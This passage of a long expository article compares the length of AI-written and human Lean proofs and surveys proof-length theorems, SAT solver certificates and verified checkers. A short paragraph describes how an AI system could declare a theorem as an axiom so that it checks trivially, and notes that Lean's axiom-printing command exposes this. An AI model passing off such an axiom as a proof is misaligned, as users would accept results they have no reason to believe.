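Aryal attributes most of the extra length over mathlib to automation. When a proof calls a tactic such as `omega`, which settles statements of integer arithmetic, the tactic adds its own proof to the term, and that proof is often highly repetitive. OpenAI's proofs call automation 21% of the time, compared with 4% for mathlib's. If one picks a project at random from each library, OpenAI's has more steps per theorem 87% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure falls to 73% when only proofs that call no automation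 are compared, so automation accounts for a good part of the difference but not all.

Automation also affects the realized share, because authors can't name a subproof inside a tactic's output. Among proofs that call no automation, the share is 55% for OpenAI and 33% for sphere packing, against 86% for mathlib and 82% for human research code. Restricting the comparison to these proofs largely removes the gap between mathlib and human research code, but not the gap for OpenAI. Automation doesn't explain the useless claims, since OpenAI's redundancy exceeds mathlib's about as reliably in these proofs as in the full set.

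Aryal also compared the kinds of steps that proofs take, after removing names and most of the mathematical content. For a baseline, Aryal measured how far the mix of steps in random sets of mathlib projects was from the mix in the remaining projects. OpenAI's mix is 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as this baseline distance. Treating each call to automation as a single step reduces the figure to 3.7. For human research code, the same adjustment reduces it from 1.8 to 1.1, about what chance would produce. OpenAI's proofs stand out partly for stating an equation as a separate claim, proving it with `omega`, and using it once.

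### Other explanations for the gap

Mathlib is an unusual baseline. Its contributors review, shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them, and they state lemmas in general form for reuse, whereas the AI-written projects aim at specific results. The test for useless claims compares each proof with its own cut-free form, so it does not depend on a model of good style. Still, mathlib would be expected to have fewer useless claims if its reviewers have been removing them for years. Human research code is a fairer comparison, and OpenAI's proofs do worse than that too. But the human sample has only 11 compiled projects from two efforts, against 1,193 mathlib projects, so its figures are imprecise.

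Software versions also bias the samples. Many theorems written for older versions of Lean no longer compile, so Aryal dropped 20% of the sphere-packing theorems, 11% of the Putnam ones and 67% of the IMO ones. Longer proofs break more often, so the remaining proofs tend to be short. Only 29 IMO proofs are left, so that row of the table is weak evidence. OpenAI's sample avoids this problem because Aryal used the mathlib version that OpenAI wrote its library for.

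Subject matter is harder to rule out as an explanation, because mathlib and OpenAI's library cover different areas of mathematics in different proportions. Aryal compared the two within each area only for the source text, where OpenAI's projects differed from mathlib's in all 17 shared areas. Aryal reports no such comparison for step types or cuts, and some of the remaining difference in step types, such as OpenAI's long chains of inequalities, may come from the mathematics.

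Anthropic's Claude Code wrote all the analysis programs under Aryal's direction, so errors in the measurements are a concern. Aryal tested the programs against theorems that every proof must obey. One test failed for more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to, which led Aryal to find two bugs. After further corrections, every proof passed.

The realized share detects only identical subproofs, a limitation that more data would not fix. Mathematicians usually state a lemma with a variable in it and apply it to different objects. In the doubling example, each of the 2^n steps concerns a different object, so the cut-free proof repeats nothing exactly. Aryal's procedure would therefore find nothing to save, even though lemmas can shorten the proof exponentially. Hetzl and colleagues designed an algorithm that finds general lemmas. It collects the terms that a cut-free proof substitutes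 for its variables, finds a compact grammar that generates them, and constructs lemmas from that grammar. They proved that it achieves exponential compression on a suitable family of proofs. Nobody has run such a method on Lean libraries of this size, so it is unknown whether AI systems or people are better at using general lemmas.

### What missing and useless lemmas cost a checker

Most real proofs are far from the worst case. Even if reusing a repeated part added nothing to a proof's size, sharing would halve the size of only 2.1% of mathlib's proofs. Towers of exponentials arise when eliminating one cut creates another, and Aryal found that this happens in 0.8% of mathlib's proofs and 1.9% of OpenAI's. But some mathlib proofs consist of hundreds of nested cuts, and their cut-free forms would be 2^300 to 2^450 times as large.

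These figures cover only claims inside a single proof, not the lemmas it cites from elsewhere. Aryal also found that copying a project's own lemmas into the proofs that cite them makes the median mathlib project about 2.1 times as large and the median OpenAI project about 2.8 times as large. This leaves the lemmas of other projects in place. Much of the saving may come from the library as a whole, so Aryal's figures don't show that mathematics could manage without lemmas.

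A claim that is used only once adds little to checking time. The checker has to read two extra steps and the claim's statement, and confirm that the claim's proof matches the statement, but it would have to check the proof itself anyway. Unused claims waste more time, because the checker verifies proofs that aren't needed, but they make up only about 2% of the cuts in OpenAI's proofs.

Missing lemmas make a proof larger, but a checker can recover some of the loss by storing each distinct part once and remembering the result of checking it. This full sharing lets it reuse a repeated subproof that the author never named, without the extra steps that naming takes. On average, naming repeated subproofs makes OpenAI's cut-free proofs about 8% smaller, while full sharing makes them about 18% smaller. The savings can be much larger in computational proofs. Mathlib's proof that the Cartan matrix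 of E8, an 8-by-8 matrix, has determinant 1 takes 561,653 nodes, and its author's cuts save nothing. Naming the repeated parts would reduce it to 21,052 nodes, and full sharing would reduce it to 8,156.

Storing identical parts of a proof only once cannot replace a general lemma, because the checker would have to detect that two different subproofs are instances of the same argument. In the doubling example, a checker that shares identical parts still has to go through all 2^n steps.

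## How stronger axioms shorten proofs

A lemma shortens a proof without adding assumptions, because it has its own proof. An axiom is a new assumption, but it can shorten proofs much further. Removing the lemmas from a proof lengthens it to at most a tower of exponentials, whose height one can calculate in advance. Removing an axiom can lengthen proofs beyond any computable bound, even when the theorems are provable without it.

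### Gödel's theorem of 1936

First-order arithmetic has variables for natural numbers only. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of natural numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. In a short note of 1936, Gödel compared the lengths of proofs in successive orders. Let f be any computable function. Then there are infinitely many statements A, all provable in arithmetic of a given order, for which

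```
k  >  f(l)
```

where k is the length of A's shortest proof in that order, and l is the length of its shortest proof in the next order up. For example, f(l) could be a million times l, or a tower of l twos.

Gödel measured length by step count, the number of formulas in the proof. He never submitted a proof of the theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. Mostowski proved it for symbol length in 1952, and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved a more general result for that measure in 1971. For step count, Parikh proved in 1973 that second-order arithmetic has this advantage over first-order arithmetic, and in the 1980s Parikh and Krajíček extended the result to all orders, but only for languages that treat addition and multiplication as relations. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for the usual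 language, where they are functions.

### A sentence with no short proof

The argument for symbol length is a variation on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any number n, Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence G of Peano arithmetic that is equivalent to "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than n symbols".

If G were false, it would have a proof shorter than n symbols, and Peano arithmetic would prove a falsehood. So G is true and has no proof shorter than n symbols. It does have a longer proof, because only finitely many texts are shorter than n symbols, and a proof in Peano arithmetic can rule them out one by one.

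The reasoning in the last paragraph is itself a short proof of G, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods of this kind, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. Second-order arithmetic can prove it, because it can define truth for first-order sentences and show that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. It can then prove the claim for all n at once and substitute the n we want. The length of the resulting proof depends on n only through the number of symbols needed to write n down. If n is a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100), G has a short proof in second-order arithmetic but no proof shorter than a googolplex of symbols in first-order arithmetic.

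Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, proved a version of this in Lean. They measure a proof by its Gödel number, the natural number that encodes it, which in their encoding is roughly 2^n for a proof of n characters. For each number e, they construct a provable sentence whose every proof has a Gödel number of at least supexp(e). To compute supexp(e), start with e and replace the current number x by 2^x, e times over. For e = 3 this gives 8, then 256, then 2^256, so the proof must have at least about 256 characters. For e = 4 the Gödel number is at least 2^(2^65536), so the proof must have at least about 2^65536 characters. That is already more than any human could write down, though Saitou and Noguchi suggest taking e to be a billion for this purpose.

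### Almost any new axiom shortens some proofs

Moving to a higher order of arithmetic adds many axioms at once, but Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed that adding just one can shorten proofs. Let T be Peano arithmetic, or any other consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Let σ be any sentence that T does not prove. Then no computable function bounds the length of the shortest proof of a theorem of T in terms of the length of its shortest proof in T with σ added.

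Pudlak gives a short proof. Suppose there were such a function f. With σ as an axiom, the statement "σ or φ" has a trivial proof for any sentence φ, and we can calculate its length from the lengths of σ and φ. Applying f to that length gives a limit on the length of the shortest proof of "σ or φ" in T, if there is one. A computer could then find out whether there is one by checking every text up to that limit. T proves "σ or φ" exactly when T with "not σ" added proves φ, so the computer could decide what follows from T and "not σ". No algorithm can do that for a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic.

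This proof assumes nothing about σ except that T does not prove it, so σ may be false. It may even contradict T, and then every statement has a short proof from T and σ. So even a dramatic shortening is not evidence that the added axiom is true.

The argument also gives little information about which theorems get shorter proofs. The theorems it covers have the form "σ or φ", which few people would want to prove, and it doesn't identify a particular φ.

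### Proving that there is no short contradiction

Finite consistency statements give a more concrete example. Con(n) is the claim that no proof in T with n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. With n written in binary, the claim takes only about log n symbols. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove that Con(n) holds for every n. It can prove Con(1), Con(2) and so on individually, because each concerns only finitely many texts.

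Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pudlak in 1986 proved a lower bound on the length of these proofs. For some fixed ε greater than 0, every proof of Con(n) in T has more than n^ε symbols. Buss sketches the argument:

- Let φ be a sentence equivalent to "φ has no proof in T of at most n^δ symbols", for a small number δ. As with G, φ is true.
- Suppose φ were false. Then it would have a proof of at most n^δ symbols, and T could verify that proof in at most n^(δk) symbols, for some fixed k. T would then have proved both φ and its negation.
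- If δ is less than 1/k, this contradiction has fewer than n symbols (for large n), so Con(n) would be false. T can carry out this reasoning itself, and so has a short proof that Con(n) implies φ.
- A proof of Con(n) much shorter than n^δ would therefore yield a proof of φ with at most n^δ symbols, which does not exist.

Pudlak found proofs of polynomial length, whereas going through every text of n symbols would take exponentially many symbols. T cannot define truth for all of its formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any given depth, with a definition that grows only polynomially with the depth. T uses this definition to prove that if every proof of at most x symbols contains only true lines, so does every proof of at most x + 1 symbols. Applying this step n times, starting from 0, shows that every proof of at most n symbols contains only true lines. A contradiction such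 as 0 = 1 is not true, so no such proof contains one. This works for Peano arithmetic and for ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. For many theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlak reduced the length to a constant multiple of n. For a slightly extended logic, he also proved a nearly matching lower bound, proportional to n/(log n)^2.

If the consistency of T is added as an axiom, Con(n) follows by substituting n, and the proof takes a number of symbols proportional to log n. Replacing n with f(n), where f grows very fast, makes the difference larger. The proof in T then needs at least a fixed power of f(n) symbols, while the proof from the new axiom still takes a multiple of log n. Pudlak shows that this holds for every increasing computable f, provided T can prove that f(n) exists for every n and can verify individual values of f efficiently.

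Pudlak obtains an equally large saving without a new axiom by proving a slightly different statement. T can prove in about log n symbols that it has a proof of Con(f(n)). This holds because an inconsistent T proves everything, and a consistent T can prove Con(f(n)) by checking every text up to the length limit. A proof that a proof exists can therefore be far shorter than the proof itself. But to conclude that Con(f(n)) is true, one has to trust that T's theorems about what it can prove are true, which T again cannot prove about itself.

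### Counting steps instead of symbols

The argument about G does not carry over directly to step counts. Infinitely many proofs have fewer than n steps, so checking them one by one in Peano arithmetic cannot confirm that none proves G.

Counting steps also makes a stronger theorem possible. Buss proved that for each order of arithmetic there is an infinite family of statements, all provable in that order, that the next order proves in at most k steps each, for some fixed k. In the original order, no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. Logicians call this unbounded speed-up, and it implies Gödel's claim. If a function f bounded the number of steps needed in the original order in terms of the number needed in the next, every statement in the family would have a proof in the original order with at most as many steps as the largest of f(1), f(2), ..., f(k). No such f can therefore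 exist, even among functions that no computer can calculate. As with Kreisel's conjecture, no similar result can hold when length is counted in symbols.

Parikh's proof of unbounded speed-up used the finite consistency statements Con(n) of Peano arithmetic. Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that second-order arithmetic proves Peano arithmetic consistent and then gets each Con(n) by substitution, in a fixed number of steps. If Peano arithmetic also proved every Con(n) in some fixed number of steps, then by the case of Kreisel's conjecture that Parikh had proved, it would prove "for all n, Con(n)", which states its own consistency.

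Nobody had proved Kreisel's conjecture for the usual language, so Buss had to find another way. One of the two proofs uses sentences that, like G, refer to their own lack of short proofs, and expresses them through polynomial equations in whole numbers. The other avoids self-reference. Polynomially many symbols are enough to prove finite consistency statements that count steps, but in a 2021 talk Buss listed finding a good lower bound as an open problem.

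A single new axiom can also produce unbounded speed-up in steps. Statman and Buss showed this for any theory T with a finite list of axiom patterns and any new axiom that T neither proves nor refutes.

The condition on axiom patterns is necessary, because a strange choice of axioms can make every proof short. Buss describes a trick of Craig's for Peano arithmetic. It encodes a proof of each theorem A as a number k and adopts "A and k = k" as an axiom. A computer can recognise these axioms by decoding k and checking the proof inside it. Every theorem then follows from one axiom in a constant number of steps, but the checker still has to check the whole original proof to recognise that axiom.

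Burel (2011), in *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo*, found a less artificial version of the same effect. In Burel's systems, formulas can be rewritten by fixed rules, such as replacing "x × y = 0" with "x = 0 or y = 0", and the rewriting does not count as proof steps. With suitable rules, first-order arithmetic can reproduce proofs from higher-order arithmetic with at most a proportional increase in steps. The checker can test whether two formulas are equal under the rules in time polynomial in their size, but must repeat this work every time it checks the proof. The rules also contain the higher-order principles in another form, so anyone who doubts those principles has the same reason to doubt the rules. An unbounded saving in steps therefore need not make a proof quicker to check or weaken the assumptions needed to accept it.

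### A theorem about trees

Friedman found an example about rooted trees rather than proofs. Rooted trees are branching diagrams that start from a single point. Roughly, one tree embeds in another if you can get the first from the second by deleting branches and smoothing out points in the middle of a line. Friedman's statement is that there is a number n such that every sequence of n trees, where the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on, contains a tree that embeds in a later one.

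By Kruskal's theorem, every infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that embeds in a later one. A finite version sets a size limit for each tree in the sequence and states that, for some n, every sequence of n such trees contains one that embeds in a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this version by brute force, because some n works and there are only finitely many sequences of that length to check. But its shortest proof has a length of at least an exponential tower of 1,000 twos. Second-order arithmetic has a short proof that uses Kruskal's theorem.

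Such results are rare. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that proving that a conjecture like P ≠ NP has no short proof in ZF was a very distant goal. He also pointed out that even if someone proved this, the conjecture might still have a short proof in ZF plus the plausible axiom that ZF is consistent.

### What the savings mean for AI-written proofs

These theorems concern the shortest proofs of particular statements, most of which were constructed for the purpose. They don't predict how long a typical theorem's proof will be, or how much a new axiom would shorten it. There is no particular reason to expect an extra axiom to shorten an AI system's proof of a result in algebra or analysis.

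Lean users can also get much of this reduction in proof length already. Saitou and Noguchi's library includes a Lean proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Lean can prove each finite consistency statement for Peano arithmetic by substitution. Lean's logic also allows variables for sets, functions and much larger collections, so AI-written Lean proofs can use higher-order arguments without adding axioms.

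Most current Lean proofs use only three standard axioms: that equivalent propositions are equal, a principle for treating related objects as equal, and the axiom of choice. Letting compiled code do a calculation adds a further assumption. Lean has a command that prints the axioms a theorem depends on, so a user can easily see if an AI system has added another. The kernel accepts any axiom that is written correctly, so a system could declare even the theorem itself as an axiom and prove it in one step. Checking the proof would take almost no time, but the user would have no reason to believe the result. Less extreme axioms also replace some of the checking, which a computer can do, with a judgment about whether to believe the axiom, which the user has to make.

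Some extensions shorten proofs and require almost no additional trust. Gödel-Bernays set theory (GB) starts from ZF with the axiom of choice and adds variables for classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets. GB proves exactly the same statements about sets, so anyone who accepts them as theorems of ZF with choice can accept them as theorems of GB. Pudlak showed that GB can prove in roughly n^2 symbols that ZF has no proof of a contradiction shorter than an exponential tower of n twos. Proving the same statement in ZF takes a number of symbols that is at least a fixed power of the tower's value.

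Adding more to a theory does not always shorten proofs significantly, however. The survey *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* cites a result by Caldon and Ignjatović about primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory with no unbounded quantifiers. Allowing induction on statements of the form "there is an x such that..." shortens some proofs more than exponentially, but certain theories that also have variables for sets do not shorten them significantly further.

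Even a false axiom can be harmless in short proofs. Suppose a proof uses a doubtful axiom to conclude that some equation has no solution in whole numbers. If the equation had a solution, one could verify it by ordinary arithmetic, and the proof and the verification together would derive a contradiction. So if every derivation of a contradiction from the axioms is much longer than the proof, any solution must be too large to verify in a calculation of reasonable length.

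Buss describes an extreme case studied by Parikh, who added to Peano arithmetic a property "feasible", with the axioms that 0 is feasible, that x + 1 is feasible whenever x is, and that some enormous number θ is not. These axioms are inconsistent, because one can count from 0 to θ. But proofs may not use induction on "feasible", so any proof of the contradiction is extremely long. Parikh proved that if an ordinary statement of arithmetic has a proof from these axioms that is short enough relative to the size of θ, then it is a theorem of Peano arithmetic.

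A weaker theory can sometimes prove that a stronger one has no contradiction up to a given length. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) includes a theorem that one can add to a theory S a true axiom that S does not prove, and S will still have proofs, of length polynomial in n, that the stronger theory has no contradiction of n symbols or fewer. Someone who accepts only S could check such a proof before relying on the new axiom. But the theorem only guarantees that some such axiom exists, and does not provide a way to test an axiom that an AI system proposes.

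### Programs that search for proofs about each other

Some research on AI agents treats them as programs that base decisions on proofs, and how proof length is measured matters there too. In a standard example, two programs play a game, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if A is provable, then A" also proves A, which implies that the two programs cooperate if their searches are unlimited. Saitou and Noguchi also proved the theorem in Lean.

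Real programs must eventually stop searching for a proof. Andrew Critch's resource-bounded version of Löb's theorem replaces "A is provable" with "A has a proof of at most k characters", and implies that two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough. Counting characters, unlike counting steps, keeps the search finite. The theorem also requires a bound on how many characters it takes to prove that a given k-character proof is correct, like the bound in Friedman and Pudlak's argument. If k counted steps instead, k alone would not determine such a bound.

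## Certificates from automated solvers: minimum lengths and added hints

SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a propositional formula true, produce some of the longest proofs ever checked. A solver takes its formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables and negated variables with "or", and a solution must make every clause true. If the solver finds a solution, anyone can confirm it by going through the clauses once. If no solution exists, the solver has to supply a proof of that. The proof may be enormous, and logicians have shown that for some formulas it has to be.

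### Resolution and the pigeonhole principle

Resolution has one rule: from a clause containing x and a clause containing ¬x, infer the clause made of everything else in the two. A refutation ends with the empty clause, which nothing can make true. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example:

```
1.   x ∨  y
2.   x ∨ ¬y
3.  ¬x ∨  y
4.  ¬x ∨ ¬y
```

Clauses 1 and 2 give x, clauses 3 and 4 give ¬x, and x and ¬x give the empty clause. Three steps therefore refute the formula. A refutation can use a derived clause many times as a lemma, but every lemma must be a clause in the original variables.

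This restriction is costly for the pigeonhole principle. Suppose there are n pigeons and n − 1 holes, with a variable for each claim "pigeon i is in hole j". One clause for each pigeon states that it is in some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons states that they don't share it. For ten pigeons this makes only 415 clauses. But in 1985 Haken proved that the number of clauses in the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n. Beame and Pitassi later found a simpler proof, which gives a minimum of 2^(n/20) clauses. It goes roughly as follows:

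- Call a clause wide if at least a tenth of the possible placements (pigeon i in hole j) would make it true. Some placement then makes at least a tenth of a refutation's wide clauses true.
- Fix that placement. The wide clauses it makes true drop out, and what remains is a refutation for one pigeon and one hole fewer.
- If the refutation had fewer than 2^(n/20) clauses, repeating this would remove every wide clause while about two thirds of the pigeons were still unplaced.
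- But every refutation for that many pigeons must contain a clause that is wide even by the original standard, which is a contradiction.

Cook had already shown in 1976 that the exponential growth disappears in extended resolution, which lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. Cook's new variables describe a smaller arrangement that leaves out the last pigeon and the last hole. Pigeon i is in hole j of the new arrangement if it was there before, or if it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j. Proving that the new arrangement obeys the same rules takes about n^3 steps, so repeating the process n times reaches a contradiction in about n^4 steps. With 2,000 pigeons, resolution needs at least 10^30 clauses, while Cook's method needs a modest multiple of 10^13.

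Inequalities allow an even shorter proof that n pigeons cannot fit in n − 1 holes with at most one pigeon per hole. Pseudo-Boolean solvers treat true as 1 and false as 0, and can add constraints together. Adding the constraints "each pigeon is in at least one hole" gives a total of at least n, while adding the constraints "each hole has at most one pigeon" gives a total of at most n − 1. These bounds contradict each other, so the proof is finished after about 2n additions.

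Checking time is at least proportional to symbol length, so Haken's theorem limits every checker that reads resolution proofs in full and every solver that writes them out. It doesn't limit checkers for extended resolution or for inequalities. The theorem also gives no useful bound for small cases, since 2^(n/20) is less than 2 for ten pigeons. In practice, proofs for ten pigeons are already large, and the certificate in Szeider (2026), *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, takes up 63.4 megabytes.

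### From DRAT to LRAT

A modern solver tries out values for the variables, and when it runs into a conflict, it learns a new clause that rules out the cause. DRAT, the standard certificate format, is a list of these learned clauses, along with notes on which clauses the solver has deleted. LRAT adds a number for each clause and a list of hints, which are the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it. With x written as 1 and y as 2, certificates for the small formula above look like this:

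```
DRAT:   1 0                LRAT:   5  1 0  1 2 0
        0                          6  0  5 3 4 0
```

A zero marks the end of a list. The first LRAT line derives clause 5, which is x, from clauses 1 and 2. The second derives the empty clause from clauses 5, 3 and 4. The DRAT file has 3 numbers and the LRAT file has 12.

To check the clause x, a checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x follows. This test is called reverse unit propagation. With the DRAT file, the checker has to find clauses 1 and 2 itself. In a large formula, it may have to work out thousands of forced values to accept one line, as Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) explain in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, which introduced LRAT. With the LRAT file, the checker looks up the two clauses in the order given.

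Reading the hints backwards also gives a resolution proof. For the last line, resolving clause 4 with clause 3 gives ¬x, and resolving that with clause 5 gives the empty clause. An LRAT file that uses only this kind of step is therefore a resolution refutation in another notation, and Haken's bound applies to its total number of hints.

Both formats also allow clauses that don't follow from the formula, provided that adding them cannot rule out every solution. The test for such a clause C uses one of its members, l. For every clause D that contains ¬l, the checker combines C with the rest of D and confirms by unit propagation that the result follows. If a solution makes C false, changing l to true makes C true. Only clauses that contain ¬l could become false, and the test guarantees that each of those has another true member. Definitions of new variables pass the test, and Heule, Kullmann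 and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, note that DRAT is as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial. Short DRAT proofs of the pigeonhole principle therefore exist, but a solver still has to find the definitions. Szeider ran the solver CaDiCaL with new variables switched off, so its certificate for ten pigeons had to be a resolution proof.

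Deletions reduce the memory and time needed for checking, because the checker has fewer clauses to store and search. In one 491-gigabyte certificate, Szeider found that at most 0.2% of the added clauses were in use at any moment.

Trimming removes clauses that the proof does not need. The checker drat-trim can work backwards from the empty clause, marking the clauses that each justification uses and skipping any unmarked learned clause. In a sample run shown in *[SAT] UNSAT proofs* (2022), it needed 8,499 of the formula's 32,270 original clauses and 156,638 of the solver's 244,611 learned clauses, so the proof did not need more than a third of the learned clauses.

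### The cost of finding the hints

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) measured how much time hints save, using GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT, on 280 formulas from SAT competitions. A C program checked all the hinted proofs in 844 seconds. Without hints, drat-trim took 109,214 seconds on the same trimmed proofs, about 130 times as long.

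However, the hints came from a modified drat-trim, which took 281,516 seconds to do the search and record the results. Someone who checks each proof only once would therefore have saved no time.

Hints were still useful because they make the checker simple enough to verify. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp wrote a checker in the proof assistant Coq and proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. The theorem covers every list of hints, so a mistake in finding the hints can make the check fail but cannot make the checker accept a false result. The fastest version checked all 280 proofs in 186,599 seconds, which is over 200 times slower than the C program but faster than finding the hints.

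Verified checkers soon became faster. On one proof with 68,667 added clauses, Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues report that a verified LRAT checker in Coq took 8 minutes and 25 seconds, while one in the theorem prover ACL2 took less than 9 seconds.

They also expected that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down significantly. But a solver has already identified the clauses it used when it learns a new one, so a checker that searches for them repeats work. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL*, extended CaDiCaL to write the hints as it solves, and found that this substantially reduced the total time for producing and certifying proofs.

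Once a file contains hints, its size is a good guide to checking time. Szeider ran several checkers on certificates of 63 megabytes, 276 megabytes and 58.7 gigabytes. The largest file is over 900 times the size of the smallest, but the standard unverified checker took 10 to 13 CPU seconds per gigabyte across the three, and Szeider's Lean-based checker took 47 to 53. A DRAT file's size is a less reliable guide, because it doesn't show how much searching each line will take.

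### Two very large proofs

Heule, Kullmann and Marek asked whether the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a² + b² = c². The largest n for which this is possible is 7,824, and a computer can check such a division in a second. Proving that no division works for n = 7,825 required splitting the problem into a million cases, took about 35,000 CPU hours, and produced a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes. Checking that proof took another 16,000 CPU hours.

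The proof in Heule (2017), *Schur Number Five*, is about ten times as large. It shows that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 161 with five colours gives some a, b and a + b the same colour (a and b may be equal). Some colourings of the numbers from 1 to 160 avoid this.

Figures for both problems cover the whole process, from solving to verified checking. The Pythagorean triples figures come from a rerun by Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp. The rerun reused the original division into cases, so its solving time excludes the time spent finding that division.

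| | Pythagorean triples (rerun) | Schur number five |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | 1.4 CPU years | 14 CPU years |
| Proof without hints | 175 TB | 880 TB compressed |
| Finding the hints | 2.4 CPU years | 20.5 CPU years |
| Proof with hints | 389 TB | 2,180 TB compressed |
| Verified checking | 7.1 CPU years | 15.6 CPU years |

Hints made both files more than twice as large. For Schur number five, the factor is higher before compression, because LRAT files compress better. Heule's compression rates imply uncompressed sizes of about 2,000 terabytes without hints and 7,000 with them. For both problems, finding the hints and checking the result took longer than solving, though for Schur number five the verified check alone took about as long as solving.

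The Pythagorean proof takes up 200 terabytes, which almost nobody can download, and compression only reduced it to 14 terabytes. Heule and colleagues therefore published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they divided the problem into cases. A reader can use it to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and then check the proof in 16,000. The certificate is about 3,000 times smaller than the uncompressed proof, but using it nearly doubles the work of checking. The link to the certificate was dead when Szeider tried it in August 2026.

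### Verified checkers and SMT certificates in 2026

Verified checkers can now be fast. In Philipp's project, AI agents (mostly Claude Opus 5.5) wrote an LRAT checker in Rust and a machine-checked proof of its correctness. On 65 proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, it was as fast on one thread as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in the comparison. On eight threads it took 38% of lrat-trim's time, because the hints on each line let the checker verify that line separately from the others. Philipp ran these tests on one laptop that was also doing other work, so the timings are only indicative. Philipp also found errors that could lead three existing checkers, including drat-trim, to accept wrong proofs.

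SMT solvers extend SAT solvers with theories such as arithmetic, so their certificates need more kinds of hints. For linear inequalities, the hint is a list of multipliers. For example, the inequalities 2x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2 can be given the multipliers 1, 2 and 1. Adding the multiplied inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. A checker only has to multiply and add, without running the algorithm that found the multipliers.

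Philipp extended the SMT solver z3 to write such certificates, and tested them on Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs by sending queries to z3. Verified checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 queries. Certifying the queries and confirming that Verus had translated its final verification step correctly took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus's own run. The ratio varied widely between packages, with the checks taking seven times as long as Verus for one and 0.6 times as long for another. All the programs, including the checkers, were Philipp's own, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't show how well the format would handle other people's code.

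The same project produced certificates for clingo, a solver for rule-based problems. These certificates include steps that add inequalities. Two verified checkers accepted 15,662 of the certificates, and 31 further runs gave no valid proof.

### Importing certificates into Lean

An external checker only outputs a verdict. To use the result in a larger Lean proof, a user must turn it into a Lean theorem. The direct way is to translate every line of the certificate into a proof step for the kernel. Lean's main library has a command for this, but it ran out of memory on Szeider's 63-megabyte certificate for ten pigeons.

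The alternative is to write the checker as a function in Lean and prove once that if it returns "true", the formula has no solution. Importing a certificate then only requires running the function. For large certificates, Lean runs it as compiled code and records the outcome as an axiom. Lean's built-in command for problems about fixed-length binary numbers, `bv_decide`, uses a verified LRAT checker in this way, as *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) explains.

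Szeider adapted that checker to read a certificate while the solver is still writing it, so that nobody has to store the file. The 276-megabyte certificate shows what the import costs:

| Checker | CPU seconds | Memory (GB) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa (verified, reads a binary version) | 0.72 | 0.03 | verdict |
| lrat-check (unverified) | 2.77 | 0.04 | verdict |
| cake_lpr (verified down to machine code) | 8.26 | 8.93 | verdict |
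| Lean, reading a stream | 13.1 | 1.58 | theorem |
| Lean, loading the whole file | 24.6 | 4.41 | theorem |

Lean takes 15 times as long as lrat_isa when both read the same binary version, but importing still usually takes less time than solving. Szeider's largest completed theorem is that 312 is the smallest n for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to n in red and blue contains 3 evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. Solving took 4,045 CPU hours and produced 25.9 terabytes of certificates, which Lean imported in 1,087 hours. A problem about cliques in a graph was an exception. It took 51 hours to solve and 199 to import, and Lean spent 180 of those 199 hours on the part of the proof that rules out symmetrical cases.

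The biggest test was the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The solvers produced 174 terabytes of certificates. Lean's checker accepted all of them, and checking took an estimated 21% of the solving time. Szeider does not claim the theorem, because an early version of the tool recorded the results as axioms that contradict one another. Correcting this would require solving the whole problem again, since the certificates no longer exist. Streaming saves storage, but anyone who wants to recheck a streamed result must likewise run the solver again as well as the checker.

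## Short proofs that require long computation to check

Hints lengthen a solver's certificate to reduce the checker's work. Lean's logic also allows the opposite, where a proof omits a calculation and the kernel must do it before accepting the proof.

### Definitional equality

Two Lean expressions are definitionally equal if the logic's rules of computation, such as unfolding a definition or applying a function to its argument, turn them into the same expression. The kernel treats such expressions as interchangeable, so replacing one with the other takes no proof step.

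Addition of natural numbers, for example, has two defining equations, where succ n is the number after n:

```
a + 0       =  a
a + succ n  =  succ (a + n)
```

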